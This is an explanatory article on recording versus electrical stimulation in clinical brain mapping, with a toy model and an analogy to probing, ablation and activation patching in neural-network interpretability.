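# Recording versus stimulation: what brain mapping implies for finding causally necessary components in neural networks

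## What recording and stimulation measure, in brains and in neural networks

Functional brain mapping identifies which parts of a particular person's brain support abilities such as speech and movement. Surgeons need such a map when they remove a tumour or the tissue where a patient's epileptic seizures begin. Removing too little leaves disease behind, and if surgeons remove the wrong tissue, the patient may lose words or the use of a hand. Anatomy is only a rough guide because language areas vary in position from person to person, so surgeons test the patient's own cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain.

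Surgeons can map a patient's brain by recording or by stimulation. In electrocorticography (ECoG), electrodes placed directly on the surface of the brain record its electrical activity while the patient listens, speaks or moves. The sites that are active during the task make up the recording map. In stimulation mapping, the surgeon passes current through electrodes during a task and checks whether it disrupts the patient's performance or evokes a response such as a twitch. The sites where either happens make up the stimulation map. The two maps overlap but are not identical.

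Researchers who study artificial neural networks use methods similar to recording and stimulation. A network such as a language model computes its output through layers of simple numerical units, and researchers can read the units' values or change them and observe the effect on the output. Reading is usually easier than changing, for both surgeons and computer scientists, but it is harder to tell how much a reading reveals about what the system depends on. To judge that, it helps to know first what the electrodes physically measure.

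### What a surface electrode picks up

A clinical ECoG contact is a metal disc two or three millimetres across, set with others in a flexible sheet. The voltage at the disc comes from currents in the fluid around neurons, as Logothetis and Wandell (2004) describe. When a neuron receives input, positive ions flow into it at the site of the input, run along its branches, leave elsewhere and return through the surrounding fluid. The fluid has some resistance, so the returning current produces a small voltage, and an electrode registers the weighted sum of these voltages over many cells.

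The weights are very uneven. Signals from pyramidal cells add up strongly because the main branches of these large neurons run parallel to one another and at right angles to the cortical surface. Neurons that lie sideways contribute little or nothing, and currents that run in opposite directions cancel out. A flat trace is therefore weak evidence that the tissue underneath is idle.

For mapping, researchers mostly use the power of this signal at roughly 60 to 200 Hz, called high-gamma activity. Laboratories define the band differently but calculate activity in much the same way. They filter the voltage to the band, compute the power during the task, and compare it with the power in a baseline period just before. They count a site as active if its power rises.

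The high-gamma band became popular because it appeared to track the firing of neurons close to the electrode. Ray and Maunsell (2011), in *Different Origins of Gamma Rhythm and High-Gamma Activity in Macaque Visual Cortex*, concluded that high-gamma activity largely reflects nearby spikes, the brief pulses with which neurons signal to one another. They used fine electrodes inside the cortex, so their results don't show whether a disc electrode on the brain's surface, several hundred times larger, gives an equally local signal.

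Dubey and Ray (2020), in *Comparison of tuning properties of gamma and high-gamma power*, tested whether surface electrodes sum activity over a wide area of cortex. They showed striped patterns of different sizes to four macaques with electrodes over the primary visual cortex. A larger pattern activates more cortex, but each neuron fires less because stimulation around its preferred spot suppresses it. An electrode that summed over a wide area should therefore register more high-gamma power as the pattern grows. Instead, the surface electrodes registered less, and the smallest pattern, 0.3 degrees in radius, gave the most high-gamma power in every animal, both at the surface and inside the cortex. The result comes from only 12 surface electrodes, and Dubey and Ray consider it weaker evidence than their earlier, more direct measurements, partly because surface electrodes may pick up more activity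 from upper-layer neurons that respond most to small stimuli.

Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*, recorded from eight patients during surgery. They inserted a thin probe with 384 recording channels through the full depth of the superior temporal gyrus, a strip of cortex important for perceiving speech. One patient had heard the same sentences earlier, while an ECoG grid recorded from the surface of the cortex. High-gamma power at the matching surface site correlated with the firing of neurons at all depths, and more strongly with the deeper ones. The mean correlation across 82 neurons was about 0.50. Because the two recordings took place on different occasions, this correlation reflects a shared response to the sentences and cannot show that those neurons generated the surface signal.

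More recent work has complicated the link between high-gamma activity and local firing. The Transmitter's *Recording warning* describes an experiment in which Marc Slutzky of Northwestern University and colleagues implanted 96-electrode arrays in the motor cortex of three macaques and let the signals from a single electrode control a cursor. High-gamma activity at that electrode moved the cursor up and down, and spiking there moved it left and right. Within a day or two, the animals could vary one without the other. When they raised high-gamma activity, neurons at the cursor electrode did not fire more, but neurons across the rest of the array did, and the high-gamma signal peaked about 10 to 12 milliseconds after that firing. This delay is consistent with the time a spike takes to produce a voltage change in the cell that receives it.

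This need not contradict the finding that the signal is local. Northwestern University's *Uncovering Cellular Drivers of Increased Brain Signal Activity* reports that the currents arise near the electrode, while the spikes that drive them come from neurons spread across the recorded cortex. The arrays were inside the tissue, so the result may not apply to surface grids. But it suggests that a site can appear active in a recording map because it receives a lot of input, regardless of what it does with that input.

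Logothetis and Wandell recount a cerebellar experiment in which input to the tissue increased while its output stopped. Martin Lauritzen and colleagues stimulated fibres that act through an intermediate cell to inhibit Purkinje cells, the neurons that carry the output of the cerebellar cortex. The Purkinje cells stopped firing, but blood flow and local field potentials, the slower part of the voltage signal, increased. A map based on field potentials would therefore have marked the tissue as active even though it was producing no output.

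### How far the electrode reaches

The local field potential around the tip of a depth electrode, which is inserted into the tissue, has been estimated to come from a sphere with a radius of 0.5 to 3 mm. Descriptions of ECoG sometimes mistakenly give this figure as ECoG's recording volume. Reference works usually credit the estimate to a 2003 paper by Nikos Logothetis. Logothetis and Wandell repeated it a year later, with the qualifier "most likely", and cited two earlier studies as its basis. The estimate is disputed even for depth electrodes. *Local origin of field potentials in visual cortex* (2009) combined electrode recordings with optical imaging and placed more than 95 percent of the signal within 0.25 mm of the electrode.

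Dubey and Ray separately measured how far across the cortex surface electrodes pick up signals in macaques, and summarise the work in their 2020 paper. They flashed small stimuli at many positions and mapped the patch of the visual field that produced a response at each electrode. An electrode that draws on more cortex has a larger patch. Comparing patch sizes between spikes, field potentials and surface signals gives the spread of each and cancels errors common to all of them, such as small eye movements. For a surface electrode disc 2.3 mm across, the spread had a standard deviation of about 1.5 mm, or 3 mm at two standard deviations. The corresponding figure for the fine electrodes inside the cortex was about 1 mm.

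Recordings from humans give a similar scale. In *The Listening Zone of Human Electrocorticographic Field Potential Recordings*, McCarty, Woolnough and colleagues (2022) recorded from 71 patients who heard a definition and named the word it described. They computed the correlation *r* between the voltage traces of every pair of contacts less than 30 mm apart, then fitted the curve *r* = (1 − β)^*d* for each patient, where *d* is the distance and β sets how fast the correlation decays. They doubled the distance at which *r* falls to one half. The result averaged 6.6 mm for high-gamma activity at the surface, so the correlation halves at about 3.3 mm. Lower frequencies spread further, which is another reason to map with high-gamma activity. However, the surface contacts sat 10 mm apart, so the 3.3 mm value comes mostly from the shape of the fitted curve and not from pairs of contacts at that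 distance.

Contacts in clinical grids are usually 10 mm apart, and this spacing matters more to a surgeon than exactly how far each contact records. *Probabilistic comparison of gray and white matter coverage* infers from the macaque result that a contact covers a circle of 3 mm radius, in which case the grid covers about 28 percent of the surface beneath it. Other researchers have assumed a radius of 5 mm, which would raise coverage to 79 percent. At either radius, a recording map from a standard grid is a set of samples with gaps between them. The same paper argues that a single radius is unlikely to suit all brain areas and states, because the signal depends on how many cells are active, how well they synchronise and how they lie relative to the electrode.

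### A sharper recording is still a correlation

Finer grids would close the gaps, but recording has a second limit that remains at any resolution. It can show that activity at a site correlates with a task, but not whether the task would fail without that site. Testing this requires changing something, which recording does not do.

Leonard and colleagues used probes that record at about the finest resolution available in humans. They isolated 685 neurons at nine sites, and 61 percent of these responded to speech. Some fired for nasal consonants such as /m/ and /n/, others for particular vowels, for pitch or for the onset of a sentence. Surgeons removed all of this tissue in the same operation, as planned. Stimulation mapping had indicated that the sites were not critical for language, except for one positive site that the surgeons removed because the patient's seizures were severe. So surgeons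 can judge cortex safe to remove, based on stimulation, even when its individual neurons carry detailed information about speech. Stimulation can mislead, since current can disturb or excite tissue well away from the electrode, and a negative result does not prove that the tissue did nothing for language. Still, the surgeons could not have determined from the single-neuron recordings alone whether to remove the tissue.

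The same study contains a smaller example of the problem. The firing of neurons at the probe correlated at more than 0.5 with high-gamma activity at most of the ECoG electrodes along the gyrus, including some too far away for those neurons to add measurably to the signal. All these sites were responding to the same sentences, which was enough to produce the correlations.

Intervention has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to recording. Cutting out a block of cortex provides little information about which cells in the block mattered. But if the patient can no longer name objects afterwards and nothing else has changed, the block was doing something that naming required.

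### Necessary, sufficient and decodable

A component, meaning the part under test, is *necessary* for a function if the function fails when that component is removed or disrupted and everything else is left unchanged. It is *sufficient* if activating it produces the effect, given the state of the rest of the system. Information is *decodable* from a component if a trained readout can recover it from the component's activity, whether or not the system uses that information.

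A toy system with three units shows how the terms come apart. The input *x* is either 0 or 1, and the units A, B and C each copy it. The output is the larger of A and C:

output = max(A, C)

Nothing reads B. To remove a unit is to set it to 0, and to switch it on is to set it to 1.

| Input *x* | Change | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | remove A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
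| 1 | remove B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | remove C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | remove A and C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | switch on A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | switch on B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The input can be decoded perfectly from each of the three units, so a recording map of this system would include A, B and C. A map made by removing one unit at a time would be empty, because no single unit is necessary. A and C are necessary only as a pair, since either can replace the other. If the experimenter instead switches on one unit at a time while *x* is 0, the map contains A and C, since each is sufficient in that state.

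These three maps describe a system whose wiring is completely known, and they differ even though none of them is wrong. Removing one unit at a time gives the same result for A, which contributes to the output, as for B, which does not, so this test alone cannot distinguish a backup unit from an unused one.

The rest of the system can also make A necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the output were the smaller of A and C. Removing A alone would then break the output, and switching on A alone when *x* is 0 would do nothing. A's own activity would be the same as before, so no recording from A could reveal the change.

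### Reading and changing a neural network

In an artificial network, the component under test may be a single neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text), the activations at one layer and position, or a direction in the space of those activations. Activations are the numbers the network computes on its way from input to output. The experimenter can read every activation exactly, so the recording has none of the gaps or blurring of the ECoG grid. The second limit remains, because Unit B can be read exactly too.

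The counterpart of recording is the *probe*. A researcher trains this small classifier or regression to read a property from a model's internal activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded from those activations.

Researchers can intervene on a neural network in several ways. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input, to test whether the model needs it. *Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from a run on a different input. In the toy system, copying A from a run with *x* = 1 into a run with *x* = 0 turns the output on, while the reverse copy leaves the output unchanged because C is still at 1. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the model's activations to push the output one way, and is the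 closest of the three to switching on a unit. The results of ablation and patching depend on how researchers carry them out, much as the results of brain stimulation depend on the path of the current.

The question is how often components identified by recording or probing prove necessary when someone intervenes on them, and how often recording misses necessary components. Surgeons have used both recording and intervention on the same brains for decades, in operations where mistakes could impair patients' speech, and interpretability researchers have begun to use both on the same models. The surgeons' findings may apply only partly to neural networks, because surgeons can make only a few, inexact interventions in a brain, whereas researchers can restore a network after each intervention and run it again.

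## How electrical stimulation reveals function, and where it misleads

Clinicians build a stimulation map one pair of electrodes at a time. At Johns Hopkins, epilepsy patients spend 6 to 14 days in hospital with implanted electrodes, and clinicians do the mapping in blocks of two to three hours on one or two of those days (Wang, Hays and colleagues, 2021, *Spatial-Temporal Functional Mapping Combined With Cortico-Cortical Evoked Potentials in Predicting Cortical Stimulation*).

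### A mapping session, step by step

1. The examiner tests the patient without current, to learn which errors the patient makes anyway.
2. The examiner connects two contacts to a stimulator and delivers a train of brief pulses, 50 per second, for 2 to 5 seconds.
3. The current starts at 1 milliamp (mA) and rises in steps of 0.5 mA to a maximum of 12 mA. Meanwhile, clinicians watch the recordings for afterdischarges, bursts of abnormal activity that the current sets off and that can grow into a seizure. They settle on the highest current that causes none, typically 7 to 12 mA.
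4. If the current moves part of the body, interferes with voluntary movement or causes an unpleasant sensation, the examiner does not test language at that pair.
5. Otherwise, the patient names pictures, names objects from spoken definitions or reads aloud while the examiner applies current intermittently.

A pair of contacts counts as positive for language if stimulation makes the patient answer late, wrongly or not at all in at least two trials. The patient must not have made the same errors at baseline, and the stimulation must not trigger an afterdischarge, since abnormal activity spreading from the pair could itself cause an error. All other pairs tested for language count as negative. The current flows between the two contacts, so clinicians cannot attribute the result to either one alone.

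Surgeons can also map the brain during the operation itself. *Direct electrical stimulation mapping of cognitive functions in the human brain* (Mahon, Miozzo and Pilcher, 2019) describes how they wake the patient, numb the incision with local anaesthetic and touch the cortex with a hand-held stimulator. There is less time for testing, and the patient has to concentrate on a task during surgery.

Hospitals disagree on what makes a site positive. *Electrical Cortical Stimulation for Language Mapping in Epilepsy Surgery* (Zhu, Korona and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies covering 1,196 patients. Most studies required a repeated disruption, but one required errors in more than 75 percent of trials. Some counted slurred speech caused by contracting tongue or throat muscles as a language error, while others treated it as a false positive. A patient could therefore get different maps at different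 hospitals.

### What the current does to neurons

A pulse of current changes the voltage across the membranes of nearby neurons, and a large enough change makes a neuron fire. The axon, the fibre that carries spikes to other cells, is easier to trigger than the cell body. *Direct and Indirect Activation of Cortical Neurons by Electrical Microstimulation* (2006) concluded that current from a fine electrode inside the cortex mainly excites the axons of pyramidal cells.

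Which cells the current excites matters for localisation. *Stimulation with ECoG electrodes modulates cortical activity and sensory processing* (Fan, Lee and colleagues) summarises two accounts. A 1968 study concluded that current excites the cell bodies inside a sphere around the electrode tip, which grows with the current. A 2009 imaging study found a sparse scatter of active neurons instead, and concluded that the current had excited axons passing near the tip. Spikes that start in an axon can travel backwards to the cell body, so current at one point can fire neurons millimetres away.

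Fan and colleagues then stimulated the visual cortex of awake mice from the surface, using miniature ECoG electrodes, and imaged a protein that glows when a neuron is active. A single 10-millisecond pulse raised the average activity of 3,570 neurons within 67 milliseconds. Activity then fell below its starting level and was still low three to four seconds later. The early rise was stronger near the electrode, but the later fall depended much less on distance, which suggests that the local network caused the suppression. Fan and colleagues propose that the pulse strongly activates a group of inhibitory cells near the surface, which then quieten the cells below.

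The effect also depended on how active the neurons already were. Many cells in the visual cortex respond best to stripes at one orientation. When the mice saw stripes that barely drove a cell, the effect of the current added to the weak visual response. When they saw the cell's preferred stripes, the same current suppressed the strong response. This difference may help explain how stimulation can produce a sensation at rest and interfere with a task in progress. However, the experiment used single pulses of at most 0.2 mA, while clinical mapping uses long trains of pulses and larger currents.

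*The effects of electrical microstimulation on cortical signal propagation* (Logothetis, Augath and colleagues, 2010) found that stimulation can stop a signal from travelling onward in monkeys. The researchers stimulated the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. Brain imaging showed more activity in the primary visual cortex but less in the matching parts of the visual areas that receive its output. When the researchers blocked inhibition in the primary visual cortex with drugs, activity rose in all of these areas. They concluded that the stimulated input had triggered inhibition that silenced the primary visual cortex's output. As in Lauritzen's cerebellar experiment, an area could look active while sending little or nothing on.

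### Evoked responses and disrupted tasks

Duffau (2020), in *What Direct Electrostimulation of the Brain Taught Us About the Human Connectome*, divides the effects of stimulation into two kinds. A "positive response" is something new that happens to a patient at rest, such as a twitch, tingling or a flash of light. A "negative trouble" is a failure in a task that the patient is performing. (In this usage, a speech error is a negative trouble, although clinicians call the site that produced it positive.)

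Duffau attributes the difference to the site's position in the brain's networks. The primary motor cortex is the last cortical relay before signals leave for the muscles, and the primary visual cortex is among the first to receive signals from the eyes. Stimulating the motor cortex can by itself produce a movement, and stimulating the visual cortex can by itself make the patient see a flash. Language depends on several areas working together, so stimulating one of them typically disrupts a task without producing a meaningful utterance. Stimulating one bundle of fibres during naming causes errors in the sounds of words, stimulating another causes errors of meaning, and disturbing both can leave the patient unable to name anything.

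Duffau adds a third level, where current disturbs the coordination between networks. Surgeons often ask a patient to name pictures and move an arm at the same time. When they stimulate the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in directing behaviour, the patient may manage either task alone but not both together. A surgeon who tested only one task at a time would miss this effect.

Simple sensations are also easy to evoke because neighbouring neurons in sensory and motor areas respond to similar things, so exciting a patch of them partly resembles a natural signal. Neurons in higher areas have more varied and complex responses, so a crude pulse is less likely to excite a meaningful combination.

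Mahon and colleagues write that stimulation supports inferences about whether a region is necessary. This holds, within limits, when stimulation disrupts a function, but not when it evokes a response. If current at a motor site makes a finger bend, activating that site was sufficient for the movement, given the state of the rest of the brain, but this does not show that the patient would lose the movement without the site. The difference matters in practice under the Johns Hopkins protocol, because clinicians do not go on to test language at an electrode pair that produces movement, so they don't learn whether that site is necessary for language.

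Even when stimulating a site disrupts a task, the task may not depend on that site. Suppose the toy system whose output is max(A, C) has to report *x*. When *x* is 0, forcing A on causes an error, even though the system works perfectly without A. Similarly, stimulating a brain site can send disruptive signals to areas that could have worked without any input from it. *A framework for focal and connectomic mapping of transiently disrupted brain function* (2023) describes brief stimulation as typically making a network work badly rather than disconnecting it.

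### How effects spread, and how single pulses trace them

The current stays fairly local. *Intra-operative multi-site stimulation* (2017) cites work showing that current from a standard pair of electrodes spreads through roughly a half sphere of tissue. The activity the current sets off can travel much further, because the excited axons lead to other areas.

To trace these effects, researchers replace the 50 Hz train with single pulses. While the patient rests, the stimulator sends a pulse through one pair of contacts every few seconds and the other contacts record. One response is hard to separate from the brain's ongoing activity, so researchers average the recordings over many pulses. Activity unrelated to the pulse tends to cancel out, leaving a *cortico-cortical evoked potential*. A response at site B after pulses at site A shows that activity at A can influence B, directly or through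 other areas. Stimulating B and recording at A tests the opposite direction.

Wang and colleagues used at least 50 pulses for each site. *Causal Cortical and Thalamic Connections in the Human Brain* (2024) applied the method on a larger scale, with about 45 pulses for each adjacent pair among 4,864 recording sites in 27 patients. The pulse creates an electrical artefact that obscures the first milliseconds of the response, about nine in *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain* (2023). The method also cannot show whether a task uses the connection, because it measures influence at rest.

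Wang and colleagues used these potentials to test whether spread explains some mismatches between recording and stimulation. They suspected that stimulating a site with no task activity could still interrupt speech if the current reached active sites elsewhere. In five patients, a statistical model predicted the stimulation result at an electrode pair with 71.8 percent accuracy from high-gamma activity alone, and with 87.7 percent when it also used evoked potentials. The sample is small, but the improvement is consistent with some positive sites affecting language through their connections.

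In *Causal parametric language mapping with electrical stimulation during awake neurosurgery*, Belkhir, Garcea and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in 2,236 picture-naming trials with 19 patients. They used brain scans to estimate the strength of the white-matter connections between sites. Even correct answers were slower when the stimulated site was strongly connected to a site where current had caused an error. Within individual patients, physical distance explained nothing further once the analysis included connection strength. However, connection strength accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in response times.

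How far stimulation appears to spread also depends on how the spread is measured. *Direct and Indirect Activation of Cortical Neurons* reports a wider spread in brain imaging than in behaviour or single-cell recordings, because imaging also detects weak effects that do not make the receiving neurons fire. An evoked potential at a distant site therefore does not prove that the current impaired that site's function.

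The site of stimulation still matters, even though its effects spread. Belkhir and colleagues found that stimulating posterior temporal areas, which help retrieve a word's meaning, slowed patients most when the current started early relative to the picture, while stimulating areas that control speech movements slowed them most when it started late. A general disturbance of the whole language network would not produce this difference in timing.

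### What a negative result can hide

Surgeons often rely on negative results when deciding what to remove. In one landmark series that Belkhir and colleagues cite, 129 of 186 patients had no positive naming site in the exposed part of the brain.

Clinical scoring reduces each trial to success or failure. In the data that Belkhir and colleagues analysed, patients made errors in 14.1 percent of trials with stimulation and 7.7 percent of trials without it. The usual scoring ignores the other 86 percent of stimulated trials, but patients were slower on these too. It also doesn't show why a patient failed. Someone who couldn't name a cup may have had trouble recognising it, finding the word or moving the mouth. Zhu and colleagues warn that some motor sites, where current stops voluntary movement, can be mistaken for language sites because the patient falls silent.

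Belkhir and colleagues propose using response times to distinguish bottlenecks from functions that several areas share. Across all sites, each extra 100 milliseconds of stimulation was associated with a 38-millisecond delay in response. The delay was close to 100 milliseconds in areas that plan and control speech sounds, but only 21 milliseconds in part of the left temporal lobe involved in word meaning. They infer that other areas can partly compensate for a disturbance in the temporal site. The smaller delay would then be a sign of redundancy that the usual scoring misses. The evidence is indirect, though, because surgeons chose the duration for clinical reasons, and in the trials behind these figures the current was still on when patients began to answer. Slow responses may therefore partly explain the longer stimulation, if surgeons kept the current on until the patient spoke.

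Higher currents caused more errors and slower correct answers, perhaps because they affected more tissue. A clinician may miss a site the task needs by using too little current, or disturb other areas by using too much. No setting avoids both problems, and *Large-scale brain networks and intra-axial tumor surgery* (2023) notes that researchers have never formally established the best parameters.

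A negative result also applies only to the task tested. Duffau describes a left-handed patient whose language depends mainly on the right hemisphere. Stimulating a left-sided pathway for meaning may not disturb picture naming in such a patient, so the surgeon might cut the pathway. But stimulation would probably disrupt a task in which the patient matches pictures by meaning, without words. In Zhu and colleagues' review, stimulation disrupted picture naming and naming from spoken definitions at partly different sites, and no task appeared in every study.

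### How often stimulation does nothing noticeable

*Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation* (Fox, Baek and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study of silent sites. It covers 1,537 sites in 67 epilepsy patients at Stanford. A neurologist stimulated each site at 50 Hz while the patient rested, and raised the current within safe limits if nothing happened. A site counted as responsive if the patient noticed a change or the examiner saw one, such as a movement. One patient saw a blue and silver star, and another felt their fingers close by themselves.

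Only 573 sites, or 37.3 percent, were responsive. Fox and colleagues assigned each site to one of seven networks, groups of areas whose activity rises and falls together in brain scans.

| Network | Broad role | Sites stimulated | Responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor | movement and touch | 291 | 54.6% |
| Visual | sight | 182 | 51.7% |
| Salience | detecting important events | 210 | 49.5% |
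| Dorsal attention | directing attention | 71 | 39.4% |
| Frontoparietal | flexible control of behaviour | 169 | 32.0% |
| Limbic | emotion and memory | 195 | 24.1% |
| Default | memory and thought about oneself | 419 | 20.8% |

Weak current does not explain the differences. Responsive sites produced an effect at an average of 4.68 mA, while silent sites produced none even at an average maximum of 6.54 mA. *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* (2026) also found no difference in current or duration between responsive and silent trials in two regions on the brain's inner surface. Fox and colleagues suggest that highly connected areas disperse the effect along their long-distance connections. They add that noticeably changing experience there may require disturbing more neurons than a brief pulse can reach.

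The patients also received 116 sham stimulations, in which no current flowed, and reported an effect in 11 of them. If they made false reports at a similar rate during real stimulation, those reports could make up a sizeable share of the responses in the default network. The problem may be smaller, though, because one patient gave five of the 11 false reports.

The survey mainly measures how often stimulation can evoke a response in a resting patient. It does not establish that nearly two-thirds of the cortex is unnecessary, or even that stimulating those areas would have no effect during a task. A resting patient is not naming pictures, so a site where stimulation would block naming could easily be counted as silent.

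### The dispute over the gold standard

Mahon and colleagues call stimulation the clinical gold standard for finding the margins of tissue that surgeons can safely remove. It has remained so for over half a century, even though clinicians now have many other ways to map the brain. Its great advantage is that surgeons can briefly disturb a site in the patient they are about to operate on, watch what fails, see the ability return before they cut anything, and then repeat the test. Mahon and colleagues accept that scientists do not fully understand how stimulation works, but argue that similar uncertainties affect other methods.

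Duffau defends electrical stimulation but doesn't claim that its effects are confined to the tissue under the electrode. He describes each responsive site as an "input gate" to a larger circuit, and argues that stimulation identifies places where a brief disturbance can make the circuit fail. He reports that repeated stimulation of the same site reproduces the same response, and that adding new tasks to the mapping has reduced lasting deficits in the abilities those tasks cover.

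Borchers, Himmelbach and colleagues (2012), in *Direct electrical stimulation of human cortex*, questioned whether the method deserves to be called the gold standard. According to Mahon and colleagues, who cite this article among others, a central difficulty is that stimulation sometimes helps processing and sometimes interferes with it, probably depending on the site, task, timing and current. Wang and colleagues add that clinicians have little control over which neurons the current interrupts, and cannot easily rule out effects elsewhere in the brain. Ritaccio, Brunner and Schalk, in *Electrical Stimulation Mapping of the Brain*, note that the clinical evidence consists largely of small retrospective studies, and that hospitals have mostly inherited their protocols. Some patients lose abilities after surgery despite mapping.

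Stimulation also cannot simulate the months after an operation, when other areas may take over what the removed tissue did, because testing one site does not reveal which others could replace it. The resulting map does reflect any adaptation to disease that has already happened. Mahon and colleagues describe a series of patients in whom surgeons stimulated a fibre bundle that connects to the front of the temporal lobe. The current caused naming errors only in patients without long-standing disease in that region. In the others, language had apparently reorganised so that naming no longer depended on the bundle.

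Much of the disagreement comes from using one test for two purposes. Duffau himself points out that a surgeon can stop cutting wherever current causes a deficit, without knowing the mechanism, but that a scientist needs to know the mechanism to draw conclusions about how the brain is organised. The surgeon's rule also has a drawback, because if the current caused the deficit by disturbing another area, the surgeon may leave behind diseased tissue that they could have safely removed.

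## Recording and stimulation compared in the same patients

In patients with implanted electrodes, clinicians can record from a site during a task and stimulate the same site in another session, which allows a direct comparison. Most published comparisons test whether recording could replace some stimulation, since recording is faster and cannot set off a seizure. They treat the stimulation map as correct and count every disagreement as an error in the recording map. But the stimulation map can also be wrong, so the resulting figures measure how well the two maps agree, and only indirectly how well either one identifies necessary tissue.

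### How researchers score the agreement

Every site that clinicians have both recorded from and stimulated falls into one of four groups.

| | Positive on stimulation | Negative on stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the recording | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Inactive in the recording | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

*Sensitivity* is the share of stimulation-positive sites that are also active, TP / (TP + FN). *Specificity* is the share of stimulation-negative sites that are also inactive, TN / (TN + FP). The *diagnostic odds ratio* combines all four counts:

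odds ratio = (TP × TN) / (FP × FN)

A value of 1 means that activity and stimulation results are unrelated, and higher values mean closer agreement.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on how much activity a site must show to count as active. Lowering this threshold adds sites to the recording map, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. To compare methods without choosing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 if activity is no better than chance at separating positive from negative sites, and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

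### Naming pictures during both tests

In *Electrocorticographic high gamma activity versus electrical cortical stimulation mapping of naming*, Sinai, Bowers and colleagues (2005) used nearly the same task for recording and stimulation. Thirteen epilepsy patients named line drawings aloud while the researchers measured activity between 80 and 100 Hz, and clinicians used some of the same drawings during stimulation. The researchers calculated agreement for 12 sites per patient, the average number with significant high-gamma activity. Sensitivity for naming was 38 percent and specificity was 78 percent, so the recording map missed about three in five of the sites where current disrupted naming.

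Naming aloud also uses the mouth. Clinicians could not test naming at sites where current disturbed the lips or tongue, although those sites could be active while the patient spoke. When the researchers also counted mouth disruption as a positive result, specificity rose to 84 percent and sensitivity to 43 percent. Mouth movements therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement.

A different threshold would not have removed it either. According to Wang and colleagues, low thresholds in this study gave high sensitivity but low specificity, and high thresholds did the reverse.

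### The pooled evidence

*ECoG high-gamma modulation versus electrical stimulation for presurgical language mapping* (Arya, Horn and Crone, 2018) combined ten studies, the largest with 17 patients. Picture naming was the most common task.

| Measure | Range across studies | Pooled estimate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.23 to 0.99 | 0.61 (0.44 to 0.76) |
| Specificity | 0.48 to 0.96 | 0.79 (0.68 to 0.88) |
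| Diagnostic odds ratio | 1.45 to 376.28 | 6.44 (3.47 to 11.94) |

The area under the summary curve was 0.77. Arya and colleagues concluded that high-gamma mapping is specific but not sensitive, and that it can "fairly reliably" pick out the sites that stimulation identifies. The odds ratio shows that the two maps are related, but the individual studies range from almost no agreement to almost perfect agreement, and the pooled intervals for sensitivity and specificity overlap. The studies also used different frequency bands, pulse lengths and maximum currents, and there were too few studies to show which of these choices mattered.

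More elaborate analyses have performed similarly. *Functional mapping of language with high gamma electrocorticography* describes a model that used activity from five language tasks and each electrode's position to predict stimulation results in 12 patients. The area under its curve was 0.78, and at the threshold the researchers preferred, specificity was 0.91 but sensitivity was only 0.40. In *Combining Gamma With Alpha and Beta Power Modulation for Enhanced Cortical Mapping* (2020), ten patients compared spoken syllables with written letters. Slower rhythms, whose power falls during a task, predicted stimulation results about as well as gamma activity, with an area close to 0.7 for each band. A poor choice of frequency is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the limited agreement.

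Recording and stimulation agree better for movement than for language. *Intraoperative Techniques for Language Mapping in Brain Surgery* reports that the two methods identify largely the same sensorimotor areas. This fits Duffau's distinction between the motor cortex and the more widely distributed language network.

### Why one study found the opposite pattern

In *Passive functional mapping of receptive language areas using electrocorticographic signals*, Swift, Coon and colleagues (2018) recorded from 23 patients who listened to four short stories, each played twice, with rests in between. The recording took less than four minutes. Clinicians also stimulated 15 of the patients while they completed sentences or answered comprehension questions, which took between 1.5 and 7.5 hours. Stimulation reliably disrupted language in ten of them. Judged against stimulation, recording had a sensitivity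 of 95 percent and a specificity of 59 percent.

The choice of task partly explains the difference from the pooled results. Comparing a story with silence picks up everything the brain does with sound, including basic hearing and the processing of tone of voice. A recording map made this way will include most of the sites needed for understanding speech, as well as many others. The task also mattered in an earlier study by Miller and colleagues, which Swift and colleagues cite. Sensitivity and specificity were 89 and 66 percent when patients read nouns (an odds ratio of about 16), but 74 and 48 percent when they came up with verbs (about 2.6).

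The threshold for activity also tended to produce a large map. Swift and colleagues applied a strict statistical correction for the number of electrodes, but they averaged activity over long periods of listening, which makes small changes easier to detect. An increase of 12 percent could be enough for a site to count as active. On average, 6.7 of each patient's stimulated electrodes were active, and only 2.4 were positive on stimulation.

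The rule for matching sites affected the results even more directly. Because current flows between two contacts, clinicians usually mark both as positive even if only one matters. To allow for this, Swift and colleagues counted an electrode as active if it or one of its neighbours was active in the recording. One patient had 27 stimulated electrodes, of which 5 were positive. The recording map contained 14 active electrodes, or 25 with their neighbours. Those 25 included all 5 positive electrodes and 20 of the 22 negative ones, which gave a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 9 percent. Without the neighbours, at most 14 of the negative electrodes could have been active, so specificity would have been at least 36 percent. The perfect sensitivity also means little, because a map covering 25 of 27 electrodes would include most or all of the positive sites wherever they were.

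Swift and colleagues consider 59 percent an unfair summary because active sites tended to cluster around positive ones. In the ten patients with a positive site, 82 percent of active electrodes were within 1.5 cm of one. That is encouraging, but a 1.5 cm radius includes all the immediate neighbours in a standard grid, and the 82 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many inactive electrodes were equally close.

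The results behind these averages also varied widely between patients. Sensitivity was 100 percent in nine patients and 50 percent in the tenth, who had only two positive electrodes. Specificity ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Several of the researchers had commercial ties to mapping technology, and Swift and Coon worked for g.tec, which was developing a product for this kind of mapping.

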